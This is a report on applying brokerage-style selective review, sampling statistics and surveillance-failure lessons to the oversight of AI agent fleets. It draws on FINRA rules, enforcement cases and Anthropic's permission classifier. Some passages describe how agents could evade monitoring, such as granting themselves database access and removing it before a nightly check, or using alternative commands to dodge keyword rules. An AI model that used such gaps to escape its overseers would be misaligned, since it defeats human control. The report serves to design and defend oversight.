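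Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check as a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first flags. The design is still selective, because file reads and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier.

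Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so combining the two would have blocked 943 (89.6%).

These results are strong evidence against asking people to approve every command. They are weaker evidence against selective review, because the testers had to read a stream of mostly harmless requests, and a principal examining a few alerts might be more attentive. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Users do scrutinise some requests more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual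 permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect preference rather than danger, but the gap supports showing people larger and more meaningful units of work.

Machine review also needs supervision. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not clearly authorise permanently overwriting its history. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of ordinary use. At that rate, a fleet taking 50,000 actions a day would have about 200 blocked by mistake.

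Someone must decide whether these error rates are acceptable, update the rules and test for weaknesses that the classifier shares with the agent it checks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. With machine review, people make fewer decisions about individual actions, but each decision they make about the classifier affects every action it checks.

### Hard limits and approval before irreversible steps

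An organisation can also restrict what an agent can do, so that less depends on anyone noticing a mistake. The simplest way is to give it narrow permissions. An agent that answers customers may need to read an account but not to issue refunds. This takes more care with many agents, because an agent that can't issue a refund might ask one that can. Reid and colleagues propose passing on only the permissions each delegated task needs and checking authorisation again at every privileged action.

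*Type-Checked Compliance* and *TradeGauntlet* apply hard limits to finance, and both discuss Rule 3110. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes checks written in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. These checks always give the same verdict on the same action, which a language model may not. The paper describes Rule 3110 as a duty to supervise "systems" as well as associated persons, which is broader than the rule's wording. The approach should work better for precise limits, such as a maximum order size, than for judging whether an email is misleading.

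*TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests trading agents in a simulator where automatic gates accept or reject each order. It compares the gates with the pre-trade controls that SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires of firms with direct access to markets. Brokerage supervision therefore already combines selective human review with hard limits, and a company that copied only the review would leave out part of the model. The simulator also records which gates caused the agent to lose trades, so a firm can see the downside of each gate. However, a gate that stops an agent from trading with itself does not improve the agent's judgement, and the results do not show how the agent would behave in a live market.

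An organisation can require a person's approval before actions that are sometimes necessary but hard to undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the person and gives them no control over it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of a public collection of agent workflows, mainly before steps that were destructive, involved money, or affected live or outside systems.

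In the supplier example, approval before payment would let the overseer call the supplier while the company still had its $40,000. But the harmful step can be an earlier one that is easy to undo, as when the agent changed the bank details. If the approval screen then showed only the supplier's name and the amount, the payment would look routine.

FINRA's proposal to relax prior approval of retail communications partly conflicts with the view that irreversible actions need review beforehand, since a message cannot be unsent. FINRA and its critics might still agree on whether a particular message needs prior approval, but FINRA's eight factors do not include whether the firm can undo the harm.

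Each of these controls has a drawback. Caps on review and approval points make agents wait. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Narrow permissions take work to maintain because each new capability must be configured. Reid and colleagues add that limits tight enough to satisfy a conventional risk assessment tend to confine agents to narrow, procedural tasks. A company may accept that restriction for payments but find that it defeats the purpose of a research assistant.

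### The facts in dispute

FINRA's position assumes that a qualified person who examines a well-chosen fraction of the work will find enough serious violations. Both Mitchell et al. and Passi and Singh give reasons to doubt this, but neither paper tests it. A fair test would compare reviewers who see a risk-based selection with reviewers who see everything, using work that contains a known number of violations.

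The conditional position works only if there is a workload at which review stays reliable and agents are still worth using. If a careful review takes three minutes, a company can hire enough reviewers. If it takes half an hour of reading logs, the workload cap may be so low that the company would do better to restrict the agents or do the work itself.

Machine review can replace most human review only if the machine catches the agent's errors, including those that arise because both rely on the same model or data. Anthropic's results are encouraging for dangerous coding commands, but it is unknown whether they carry over to misleading advice or improper trades, where the violation may depend on the customer's circumstances.

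The value of hard limits depends on how often serious harm passes through a step that someone could have identified in advance. Large payments and deletions are easy to identify. FINRA and its critics would both still need some form of review after the fact for misleading wording, which is harder to identify.

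## Does selective review find the violations that matter?

US regulators accepted selective review of brokers' messages because email had made full review impractical, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007). FINRA's predecessors, NASD and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, had required firms to review all of a broker's correspondence about soliciting or carrying out securities transactions. In 1998 they let firms design review procedures to suit their own business instead. The notice does not mention any comparison of how many violations full and partial review would find.

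### How partial review entered the rules

In December 2007, FINRA issued guidance allowing firms to use risk-based principles to decide how much of their email to review, but warned that it gave no safe harbour to a firm whose supervision proved deficient. The guidance was much the same as the draft that FINRA's two predecessors had published in June, a month before they combined, in NASD's *Notice to Members 07-30* (2007). They had consulted industry experts before publishing the draft.

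Firms had no discretion over some subjects. For example, they had to identify and report customer complaints, and give written approval before certain changes were made to the account named on an order. Compliance staff had to receive copies of messages between the research department and other departments about the content of a research report. FINRA required firms to handle every instance of these matters, and let them select from the rest. But a firm has to find a complaint before it can handle it, and in a large volume of email it will probably rely on software to do so.

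Selective review of trades came later. NASD's rule required a principal to review all transactions, and Rule 3110(b)(2) still does. But under Rule 3110.05, in force since December 2014, a firm need not review each transaction in detail if it has a reasonably designed risk-based system. The system must give the firm enough information to focus on what FINRA calls "the areas that pose the greatest numbers and risks of violation". Rule 3110.06 gives firms similar discretion over messages outside the subjects that require review. When FINRA announced the rules, it explained that if software selects the trades, a principal must review its settings and document that review. In FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves FINRA Proposal to Consolidate Supervision Rules (with Lofchie Comment)*, Lofchie listed the review of transactions among the most substantial changes.

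Two industry commenters asked whether a principal could review a sample of transactions when Rule 3110.05 said "all". In response, FINRA kept the word "all" and added the sentence about detailed reviews, according to its associate general counsel, Albrecht (2013), in *File No. SR-FINRA-2013-025*. A firm can thus comply with a duty to review every trade even if no person has looked closely at most of them.

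### The objections in 2013

The proposal drew 17 individual letters and 560 copies of a form letter, which mainly concerned other parts of it. Two organisations opposed risk-based review: the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, and NASAA, the state regulators' association. They argued that its flexibility would weaken supervision and fail to protect investors.

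PIABA's *Comment Letter* called the risk-based standards "amorphous" and asked the SEC to have FINRA clarify them. NASAA (2013) objected to FINRA replacing a fixed trigger with a general duty to guard against conflicts of interest. The old rules required heightened supervision of a manager who also sold to customers once the manager's revenue passed a set threshold. A revenue threshold is crude, but an examiner can easily check whether a firm has applied it.

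Albrecht replied that flexibility would strengthen investor protection by letting firms focus on the areas of greatest concern in their own business. She said the proposal kept several fixed requirements, including the inspection cycles and the limits on who may inspect an office, and that FINRA would issue more guidance as needed. Another commenter had asked for a minimum ratio of compliance officers to brokers, but FINRA declined to set one, so the lack of a numerical limit in Rule 3110 was deliberate.

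FINRA had defended the approach more fully in its original filing, which the SEC published as a *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2013). It accepted that firms might have to prioritise because there was so much information, and argued that they would find the most harmful violations sooner if they reviewed the riskiest areas first. It described a "reasonable sampling" that would show the overall level of compliance, where violations were most numerous or serious, and whether the firm needed to change its procedures. One sample can't easily do all of this. Finding serious violations quickly takes a sample weighted towards risky items, but such a sample would make the firm as a whole look worse than it is. The firm would need a random sample to estimate its overall level of compliance.

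The SEC approved the rules on December 23, 2013, finding them consistent with the statutory aims of preventing fraud and protecting investors and stating that FINRA had addressed the commenters' concerns (Federal Register, 2013). This was a legal judgement, and in the SEC's summary, neither side's argument relied on measured detection rates. Some commenters complained that FINRA had set no performance objectives or other measures for judging the rules later. Albrecht agreed that FINRA should review the rules after a suitable period to see whether they were achieving their purpose.

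PIABA's complaint about vagueness has held up well. Thirteen years later, in 2026, Collins raised much the same point in a comment asking how FINRA would judge a sampling method. The prediction that investors would be less safe is harder to assess without a record of how many violations firms caught before and after the change.

### How a lexicon selects messages

A firm first chooses the terms that will flag messages for review. FINRA suggests that the list include industry jargon, reflect the firm's size, business, customers and locations, and be broad enough to flag a meaningful sample of messages. A firm selling bond funds to retired people might include "can't lose", "guaranteed" and "text me on my own phone". The first two could indicate a misleading promise, and the third an attempt to move the conversation elsewhere.

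The software then has to match the terms to the text. If it looks only for the exact phrase "can't lose", it will miss "cannot lose" and "no way to lose". A looser rule that flags "lose" near any negative word will catch these, but it will also flag "don't lose your password".

Next, the firm removes text that would trigger pointless alerts. Brokers' emails often end with a disclaimer saying that the firm does not guarantee returns, so a search for "guarantee" would flag nearly every message. FINRA suggests that the software should be able to ignore such standard text. A firm may also want to exclude junk mail and newsletters, which are full of promises from strangers. These exclusions need care, because one that is too broad can also hide customers' complaints or brokers' own messages. (Regulators have punished firms for badly configured filters, as a later section explains.)

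Attachments and messages in foreign languages are also harder to review. FINRA warned in 2007 that lexicon software could not read password-protected or encrypted documents and could miss words in image files. Many programs can now extract text from images but still can't search a file they can't open. FINRA also expects a firm to be able to review messages in every language in which it does business with the public. If the reviewer doesn't know the language, someone other than the writer or recipient must interpret the message.

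A reviewer then examines the alerts. FINRA accepts that a firm may decide its system can be effective without reviewing every alert, provided it records its reasons in its written procedures. The firm may therefore select twice, first with the lexicon and then by choosing which alerts to review. According to the SEC's order in the Federal Register, FINRA also does not expect a firm to conduct an internal investigation of every trade in an exception report, which lists unusual trades. It does expect written criteria for deciding which trades to investigate.

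Finally, the firm revises the lexicon, adding terms that have appeared in complaints or investigations and dropping those that produce only false alerts. FINRA asks firms to evaluate their lexicons periodically, including those supplied by vendors.

### Misses and false alarms

A lexicon can miss a message that contains a violation or flag one that doesn't (a false alarm). Adding terms usually reduces misses and increases false alarms. Reviewers have to read the false alarms, but nobody sees the misses unless the firm looks for them or a customer complains.

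Suppose a firm sends 10,000 emails a day and 20 contain violations. Its lexicon flags 300 emails, including 12 of the 20. The reviewer finds one violation for every 25 alerts, compared with one for every 500 emails if she read at random. The other eight violations are among the 9,700 emails that nobody has read. From the alerts alone, the firm can calculate that 4% of them were justified, but not that the lexicon caught 60% of the violations.

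The firm can estimate how many violations its lexicon misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged messages. If it reads 5% of them, or 485 a day, it should find about eight missed violations in 20 working days. Dividing by 5% gives an estimate of 160 missed in the month. An estimate based on eight examples is rough, with a 95% interval of about 70 to 315. Still, the firm would learn that the lexicon was missing a substantial number, and the eight messages might suggest new terms to add.

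FINRA recommends that firms consider combining lexicon-based and random review because each has weaknesses. A broker can evade a lexicon by avoiding the words likely to trigger it, but his choice of words doesn't affect which messages a random sample includes. FINRA particularly suggests adding random review if a firm lacks confidence in its lexicon.

Both methods can overlook a violation that is visible only across several items. When PIABA asked for closer supervision of withdrawals, it gave the example of several clients of the same broker taking out large sums at about the same time. Each withdrawal may look normal, so a reviewer who sees one or two would have no reason to object. To find the pattern, the firm has to group the withdrawals by broker and date before it selects any for review.

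### The arithmetic of a random sample

No regulation sets a minimum or fixed percentage for random review. FINRA says only that the amount must be reasonable given circumstances such as the firm's size, business and customers. A firm may set different percentages for different branches or individuals, and a broker with a disciplinary history may warrant a higher one.

The calculations below assume that items are independent, meaning that one item being bad doesn't change the chance that another is. Agents that share a model may well break this assumption, a problem covered later in the report. The calculations also assume at first that a reviewer recognises every violation she reads.

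If a firm reviews a random 5% of its messages, it has a 5% chance of finding any particular bad one. If there are ten bad messages, the chance of missing them all is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the firm has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. It will find 0.5 bad messages on average, so even when it finds one, most of the others will remain unread.

When a fault affects a fixed share of items, the number of items reviewed matters more than the percentage. If the share is *p* and the firm reviews *n* items, the chance of seeing at least one bad item is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.1% of items, the firm must review about 2,995. That number is nearly the same for a stream of 50,000 items as for one of 5 million, so a large firm can estimate how often a common fault occurs by reviewing a very small percentage of its items.

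| Items reviewed | Chance of seeing a fault in 1% of items | In 0.1% | In 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 960 | Over 99.9% | 62% | 9% |
| 2,995 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The middle row shows how many actions the single reviewer can check in a day in the earlier example, where 100 agents take 50,000 actions a day. On the first day, she would almost certainly notice a fault that affected 1% of actions, and would probably notice one that affected 0.1%, or 50 actions. If only five actions a day were bad, she would usually see none of them.

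Reviewers also miss violations in the items they read. If they recognise only half of them, the number of items they must read to detect the 0.1% fault doubles to about 5,990. In Anthropic's experiment on permission requests, testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would need to read about 22,000 items. Reviewers of a small sample may do better than that, but a firm can lose the benefit of a large sample when reviewers read it badly.

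### How to read a clean sample

A firm that finds no violations in a sample of *n* items can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the violation rate, an approximation known as the rule of three. There may still be violations among the items it did not review.

The rule comes from the same formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance that *n* items are all clean. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time.

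After 300 clean items, the upper bound on the rate of bad actions is 1%. After 960, it is about 0.31%, so a full day of review that finds nothing wrong is still consistent with as many as 156 bad actions among the 50,000. That may be acceptable if the agents are drafting meeting notes, but the company would need much stronger evidence if they are paying suppliers.

The firm can tighten the bound by pooling clean days. Twenty of them would give 19,200 items and a bound of about 0.016%, or about eight bad actions a day. This works only if the process stays the same throughout. If the agents' model changes on the eleventh day, the first ten days provide little evidence about the new one.

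The 3/*n* rule applies only to random samples. If a firm reviews 3,000 messages because they contain suspicious words and finds no violations, it has learned that its lexicon produces false alarms, but it can't conclude that fewer than 0.1% of its other messages contain violations. Even with a random sample, if reviewers miss half the violations in the messages they read, the upper bound on the violation rate after a clean sample is about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

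### Messages that firms never captured

A sample can represent only the records from which the firm draws it. In 2007, firms' surveillance systems generally could not capture text messages, and an association of independent broker-dealers argued that firms should be free to decide, based on risk, whether to supervise texts at all. FINRA refused, reasoning that the duty to supervise depends on a message's content and audience rather than its form. It expected firms to monitor every technology their staff used for the firm's business, and to prohibit business messages on personal devices unless the firm could supervise and keep them.

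Many firms had such prohibitions and failed to enforce them. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after its staff, including senior supervisors, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email and the firm had not kept the messages. In September 2022 the SEC announced that another 16 firms had agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in total. By the end of 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms over unapproved channels and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

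The SEC has softened its policy since then. In September 2024, commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda urged the agency to rethink its approach because even firms that tried hard could not comply perfectly. Since its leadership changed in 2025, the SEC has put more emphasis on fraud and direct harm to investors than on record-keeping failures alone, though firms still have to keep the records.

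One of these firms could have read every email in its archive, found nothing wrong, and learned nothing about its brokers' WhatsApp messages. The unarchived messages may have been worse than the archived ones, because a broker with something to hide has a reason to use a private channel. Reviewing 50% of the archive instead of 5% would not correct that bias.

FINRA's 2007 guidance suggests that firms block outside email services on their networks, test periodically that the block works, and ask staff to certify that they are following the policy. Certification is weak evidence because it relies on people who have broken the policy to report themselves.

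A company that uses AI agents has the same problem if an agent can act through software that the log does not cover. The log might record that the agent ran a script but omit the 200 files the script changed, or record a request to another company's agent but not the reply. The company could look for gaps by comparing the log with records that the agent does not produce, such as bank statements, database histories and email server logs. A payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the log would reveal a gap that sampling the log could not find.

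### Rules for actions instead of words

A lexicon could still be used to search what agents write. An agent's email to a customer can contain "can't lose" as easily as a broker's. Its working notes might also contain phrases worth flagging, such as "could not verify" or "skipping this check", though the notes may not accurately describe what the agent did.

Rules can screen actions more easily than wording. A well-designed log records the command, account, amount, destination and time in separate fields, so a rule can flag any payment over $10,000, any export of customer data to an outside address, or any change to an agent's own permissions. Rules can also flag sequences, such as the earlier example of a payment soon after a change in bank details. These events are much less ambiguous than a phrase like "can't lose".

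A rule can even flag a required step that was skipped. If the company requires a confirmation call before it accepts new bank details, the software can flag every change with no record of a call. That would help catch the unsafe shortcuts Passi and Singh describe, in which an agent reaches the right result by the wrong method. But this works only if the company specified the step beforehand and the log reliably records whether it took place.

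Searching agent logs for keywords has the same weaknesses as searching emails. An agent can often achieve the same result in several ways, so a rule that flags the "delete" command may miss an agent that overwrites a file with an empty one. A text search could miss an encoded script, much as an email lexicon misses an image. If every log entry repeats the agent's instructions, including "never share a password", a search for "password" will flag every entry, just as a lexicon can flag every email that carries a disclaimer.

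Many serious violations also involve no distinctive command. An agent uses the same tools to recommend an unsuitable fund as a suitable one, and suitability depends on the customer's age, income and goals. A rule could compare some of these with the fund's risk rating, but someone would have to read the case to assess the rest. Random sampling is therefore more valuable where actions look routine and the harm depends on context.

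### Harms that should not depend on chance

Suppose one of the 50,000 daily actions is a $40,000 payment to a fraudulent account. The reviewer who reads 960 actions at random has a 1.9% chance of seeing it, and even if she does, the money has already gone. If the same fault recurs once a day, there is slightly more than a 50% chance that she will miss every instance for 35 days, by which time the company will have lost $1.4 million.

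Risk-based selection can improve these odds without adding reviewers. If 500 of the actions are payments, she could review all of them and use her remaining 460 reviews on the other 49,500 actions. She would then see every bad payment, but her chance of seeing any given bad action of another kind would fall to about 0.9%. If each payment needed a three-minute check, she could not cover them all, and the company would have to limit full review to large payments or payments to recently changed accounts.

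The improvement depends on putting the right actions in the high-risk category. If the company classed changes to bank details as routine record-keeping, the reviewer would probably never see the step that went wrong in the supplier example.

Some actions therefore need a check in every case, preferably before they take effect. Reasonable candidates include large or irreversible payments, permanent deletion of records, disclosure of confidential data and changes to an agent's own permissions. Brokerage regulation offers a precedent, since in 2007 FINRA excluded some matters from firms' discretion, such as written approval of certain account changes.

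A random sample would almost never include a harm that occurs once in a million actions, even though such a harm would happen about every 20 days in this fleet. The company can tolerate the harm and wait for complaints if each occurrence costs $20, but it needs a control designed for that event if one occurrence exposes every customer's records, even if the agents have looked reliable in years of clean samples.

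### Data that would settle the question

To find where detection fails, brokerage firms could start with violations that came to light in some other way, such as a complaint, an arbitration claim or a regulator's examination. They could then check whether each relevant message was in the archive, whether the software had flagged it, and whether a reviewer had read and cleared it. This would still miss violations that nobody discovered. For example, customers may rarely complain about misleading promises if the investments happened to do well.

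A second study would have independent experts read a large random sample of messages that the lexicon had not flagged. If one in 1,000 of these messages contains a violation, the experts would have to read 30,000 to find about 30, and more to compare different types of violation. FINRA could reduce the reading required at each firm by pooling results from many firms, provided the firms used the same definitions.

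AI agents may be easier to study than brokers, because a company can run different selection methods over the same log. Ten people could read every action from one day in roughly five working days, and the company could then check which of the violations they found each method would have selected. A single day might contain no serious violations, so the company would also need to plant some (seeded tests, discussed later) and repeat the exercise after a major change to the model.

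The results should separate serious violations from minor ones, because a method that finds 90% of formatting errors and none of the fraudulent payments could still have a high overall detection rate. They should also compare each method with random selection. Sending a random 2% of actions to a person would find about 2% of the serious violations, if the reviewer recognised all the ones they saw. If a risk-based method finds 80% with the same number of reviews, the company has good reason to trust its choice of what to review. If it finds only 5%, the risk scoring is adding very little, and the company would need many more reviewers or much tighter limits on what its agents can do.

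## What happens when alerts pile up or surveillance is misconfigured?

A firm can choose a good method of selective review and still fail to carry it out. Its software may never receive some records, its settings may not cover a kind of violation, or nobody may have time to read the alerts. US regulators have penalised brokerage firms for each of these failures, and the enforcement documents show how some went on for years.

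### Records that never reached the reviewers

LPL Financial grew faster than its email systems could handle. The systems failed at least 35 times between 2007 and 2013, according to FINRA's *LPL to Pay $9 Million for Systemic Email Failures*. Over four years, the firm failed to supervise 28 million emails that thousands of its brokers sent and received under their own business names. Over seven years, it failed to keep or review 3.5 million Bloomberg messages. When it moved to a cheaper archive, it lost access to hundreds of millions of emails, 80 million of which became corrupted.

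LPL told FINRA that it discovered the unsupervised emails in June 2011 and that no red flags had pointed to them. FINRA found that some staff had information that would have uncovered the problem as early as 2008, and that many employees knew of red flags. In 2013 it fined LPL $7.5 million, partly for these misstatements. LPL also had to set up a $1.5 million fund for customers who had brought claims against it and probably never received all the emails they were entitled to. The firm neither admitted nor denied the charges.

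At Citigroup Global Markets the gap was harder to notice because the surveillance reports arrived every day and looked complete. The firm kept a watch list of companies about which its loan traders might hold confidential information. The traders could still trade those companies' loans but not their shares or other securities. Compliance staff printed a report of the loan desks' trades and checked each company's name against the list. But the data feed behind the report contained only loan trades, so it left out the trades in shares and other securities that the staff were looking for.

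The problem began in 2002, and nobody noticed it until SEC examiners visited in 2009, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015). Staff focused on company names, and the report didn't state each trade's product type. In a 42-month sample, the loan desks made about 3 million trades in products other than loans. About 12,000 of these were in the securities of 16 companies on the watch list at the time, and almost 190,000 involved companies on a broader restricted list. Staff should have looked into all these trades, though many may have been lawful. Citigroup could permit some trades, and some companies were still on the watch list only because traders hadn't reported that their information was out of date.

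A second fault persisted after an attempted repair. In June 2009 a coding error removed one trading system's data from a firm-wide report. A compliance analyst noticed almost at once and told her supervisors, who contacted technical staff in another office, who then contacted technical staff overseas. By late 2009 the compliance team believed the report was fixed, but the data stayed missing until March 2012, after the problem had resurfaced during the SEC's investigation. Checking the report for a single test trade from the missing system would have shown that the repair had failed.

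Even when that report worked as intended, it missed a trader who bought and sold the same amount within a day, because it listed changes in the firm's holdings from one day to the next. A company that checked its AI agents' permissions once a night would have a similar problem. An agent could give itself access to a customer database, copy the records and remove the access before the check ran.

Citigroup also had trouble with an automatic restriction. In October 2007 its parent company bought a market maker, a firm that trades with customers from its own account. An investment adviser needs a client's consent before it or an affiliate trades with the client in this way, so Citigroup tried to send advisory clients' orders elsewhere. Employees were supposed to type a code on each order, but they often forgot. A database of advisory accounts provided a second check, but it was out of date,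 and the software treated any account missing from it as unrestricted. In March 2008 a programming change began removing the marks that the database check had added.

More than 467,000 orders went to the market maker before Citigroup found the programming fault in 2010. Citigroup had learned in March 2008 that the database was incomplete, but did not review earlier orders. The SEC found that such a review would have revealed more than 100,000 unauthorised trades. Citigroup repaid clients $2.5 million, the market maker's entire profit on the trades. It also paid a $15 million penalty for the surveillance and routing failures together, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2015).

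A similar routing failure could also affect proposals to restrict agents instead of reviewing them, because restrictions also depend on accurate data and working code. A company could reduce the risk by reversing Citigroup's default, so that an agent may not pay any account until someone has classified that account as safe. This would delay some legitimate payments, but complaints about the delays would reveal the gap in the data.

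The SEC had seen similar failures before. Its Citigroup order cites a 2006 settlement in which Morgan Stanley paid $10 million, partly because coding problems had left a large number of trades without surveillance. In another case, Citigroup admitted that over 15 years a coding error had omitted 26,810 trades from data it gave the SEC (SEC, 2016). That error affected reports to the regulator, not the firm's own supervision, but again the recipients of incomplete data took a long time to notice.

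### The gap in JPMorgan's trading data

The largest case comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and swaps markets and has its own rule requiring firms to supervise their business diligently. The CFTC (2024) found that between 2014 and 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities failed to bring billions of trading order messages from one exchange, more than 99% of the total on that exchange, into its surveillance systems.

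J.P. Morgan checked every quarter that its surveillance systems had received complete data, but it exempted data that came directly from an exchange, which it regarded as a "golden source" that needed no testing. The exemption overlooked errors that could arise in the connection even if the exchange's own records were perfect. J.P. Morgan had configured the connection wrongly, and it discovered the problem only in 2021, while connecting a new exchange.

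J.P. Morgan had settled a case with the CFTC in 2020 over spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel to mislead others. In the settlement, it described improvements to its surveillance. Johnson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, wrote that those improvements had failed. J.P. Morgan told the CFTC that it hadn't known about the missing data when it settled. The firm and the regulator had therefore agreed on a remedy without discovering that the surveillance left out nearly all the orders on one market.

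According to J.P. Morgan, most of the missing messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange. A fleet of AI agents could have the same problem. If a few agents produce most of the activity, a monitoring fault that affects only those agents can hide almost all of it. A company that confirmed it was monitoring 97 of its 100 agents might still be missing most of what the fleet did.

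The Federal Reserve (2024) also fined JPMorgan Chase about $98.2 million for inadequate monitoring between 2014 and 2023. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, imposed a $250 million penalty. According to Banking Dive, the OCC alleged gaps on at least 30 trading venues worldwide. The CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but agreed to offset $100 million of it against the other payments, so the three penalties totaled about $448 million. J.P. Morgan admitted the extent and causes of the gaps to the CFTC and said it had fully corrected them by 2023.

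The Federal Reserve has since lifted its order, as Price (2025) reported in December 2025 in *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan*. The OCC ended its own order on March 30, 2026, without elaborating on its reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026). The bank presumably satisfied both regulators, but other firms cannot tell from these decisions what standard of surveillance was good enough.

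### Settings that reduce alerts

FINRA fined Raymond James Financial Services $2 million after finding that, during a nine-year review period, the firm's surveillance system had failed to subject millions of emails to meaningful review. The software received many of the emails, but its lexicon of search terms was poorly suited to risks the firm should have expected, such as brokers who were in financial distress, borrowed from customers, or promoted penny stocks. *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder* (2019), published by Behavox, which sells surveillance software, describes the findings.

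The firm did revise its lexicon, but mainly to reduce false alarms, and it had no procedure for testing which violations the lexicon missed. Reducing false alarms without such a test can let more violations through. In the earlier example, a lexicon flags 300 emails a day and catches 12 of 20 violations. Suppose dropping one phrase removes 100 of those alerts, two of them justified. The reviewers now read 200 emails and find ten violations. A manager who looked only at the alerts would conclude that the system had improved, because the share of justified alerts rose from 4% to 5%, even though the share of violations caught fell from 60% to 50%.

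Raymond James also gave the team that read flagged emails too few people and resources, even as the number of emails grew. A short-staffed team has a reason to want fewer alerts, so the staffing and the settings may have been related.

Coverage was also uneven. The firm didn't apply its full lexicon to about 1,300 brokers in branches that ran their own email servers, and it left out some staff who serviced customers' accounts. Branch managers also reviewed emails by hand, but brokers chose which of their own emails the managers saw. A company would repeat that mistake if it asked each AI agent to report its own doubtful actions and reviewed only those. Besides paying the fine, Raymond James had to search its past emails for violations it might have missed.

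### How a backlog grows

Suppose the software monitoring an agent fleet produces 1,000 alerts a day. Ten reviewers, each spending six minutes per alert, together clear 800 a day. The queue grows by 200 a day, so 6,000 alerts are waiting after 30 days. If the reviewers take the oldest first, a new alert will then wait seven and a half days for review.

In the supplier example, an agent paid $40,000 to a fraudulent account and the overseer tried to recall the money. If the same fault caused one such payment a day, the agents would make seven more while the first alert waited, costing another $280,000.

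The reviewers could read the newest alerts first, which would keep some responses quick but leave older alerts unread indefinitely. Sorting by risk is better if the risk scores are accurate, because the 200 alerts left over each day should then be the least serious. The company would in effect be choosing not to review a fifth of its alerts. FINRA allows brokerage firms to make a similar choice about flagged messages if they record their reasons. In an unmanaged backlog, alerts go unread because of when they arrived, without anyone having decided that this is acceptable.

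Small additions to the team may not help much. With two more reviewers, the queue still grows by 40 alerts a day, and with three more, it shrinks by 40 a day, so clearing the 6,000 takes another 150 days. The original ten could instead keep pace with new alerts by spending 4 minutes 48 seconds on each, but the length of the queue would not show whether they were missing more violations.

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if every alert needed only one review and the same number arrived each day. If one in four alerts needs a second review, reviewers who complete 800 reviews a day finish only 640 alerts, and the queue grows by 360 a day. When the number of alerts varies, review capacity has to exceed the daily average, because reviewers who run out of work on Monday can't use the spare time for Tuesday's alerts.

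A broken data feed is harder to notice than a backlog because it makes the queue look better. Software can't flag records it never receives. If a faulty connection removed 30% of the records in this example, and alerts fell in proportion, only 700 alerts would arrive each day. The reviewers would start to catch up, and their manager might mistake the fault for an improvement.

### What FINRA counts as a review

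A team under pressure can also shorten its queue by closing alerts without thinking about them. Rule 3110.07 addresses this problem for brokerage firms by not counting a message as reviewed merely because someone opened it.

The rule doesn't specify what counts as a sufficient review. A reviewer who glances at a message for three seconds and marks it harmless leaves much the same record as one who checks it against the customer's account. A firm could show the difference by recording how long the reviewer had the message open, which other records she consulted, and why she closed the alert. Closing 200 alerts in ten minutes would be strong evidence that she hadn't thought carefully, though none of these records can prove that she had.

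Before a firm puts one principal in charge of two main supervisory offices, FINRA Rule 3110.03 requires it to consider whether he can realistically supervise both. The firm must consider his experience, capacity and time, whether he sells to customers, and how far apart the offices are, since he must be physically present at each one regularly. It must also consider each office's staff numbers, volume and complexity of business, disciplinary history and signs of misconduct.

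Most of these factors have counterparts in an agent fleet. Instead of the distance between offices, a company could consider how much the agents' tasks differ, since a reviewer who handles both refunds and software changes has to keep two sets of rules in mind. It could also consider what other work the reviewer does, how many alerts the agents generate, how hard these are to judge, and what errors the agents have made. If the company in the queue example had to write down its reasoning before deployment, as brokerage firms do, it would find it harder to overlook that ten people don't have time for 1,000 six-minute reviews.

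### Tired reviewers and their shortcuts

A reviewer's capacity may also fall during the day. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* for an automated guard that scores a coding agent's actions for risk and refers those above a threshold to a person. Of 125 actions, many chosen to be difficult, Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Actions in the last two groups count as dangerous if they go ahead without proper review.

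The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions referred at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
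|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
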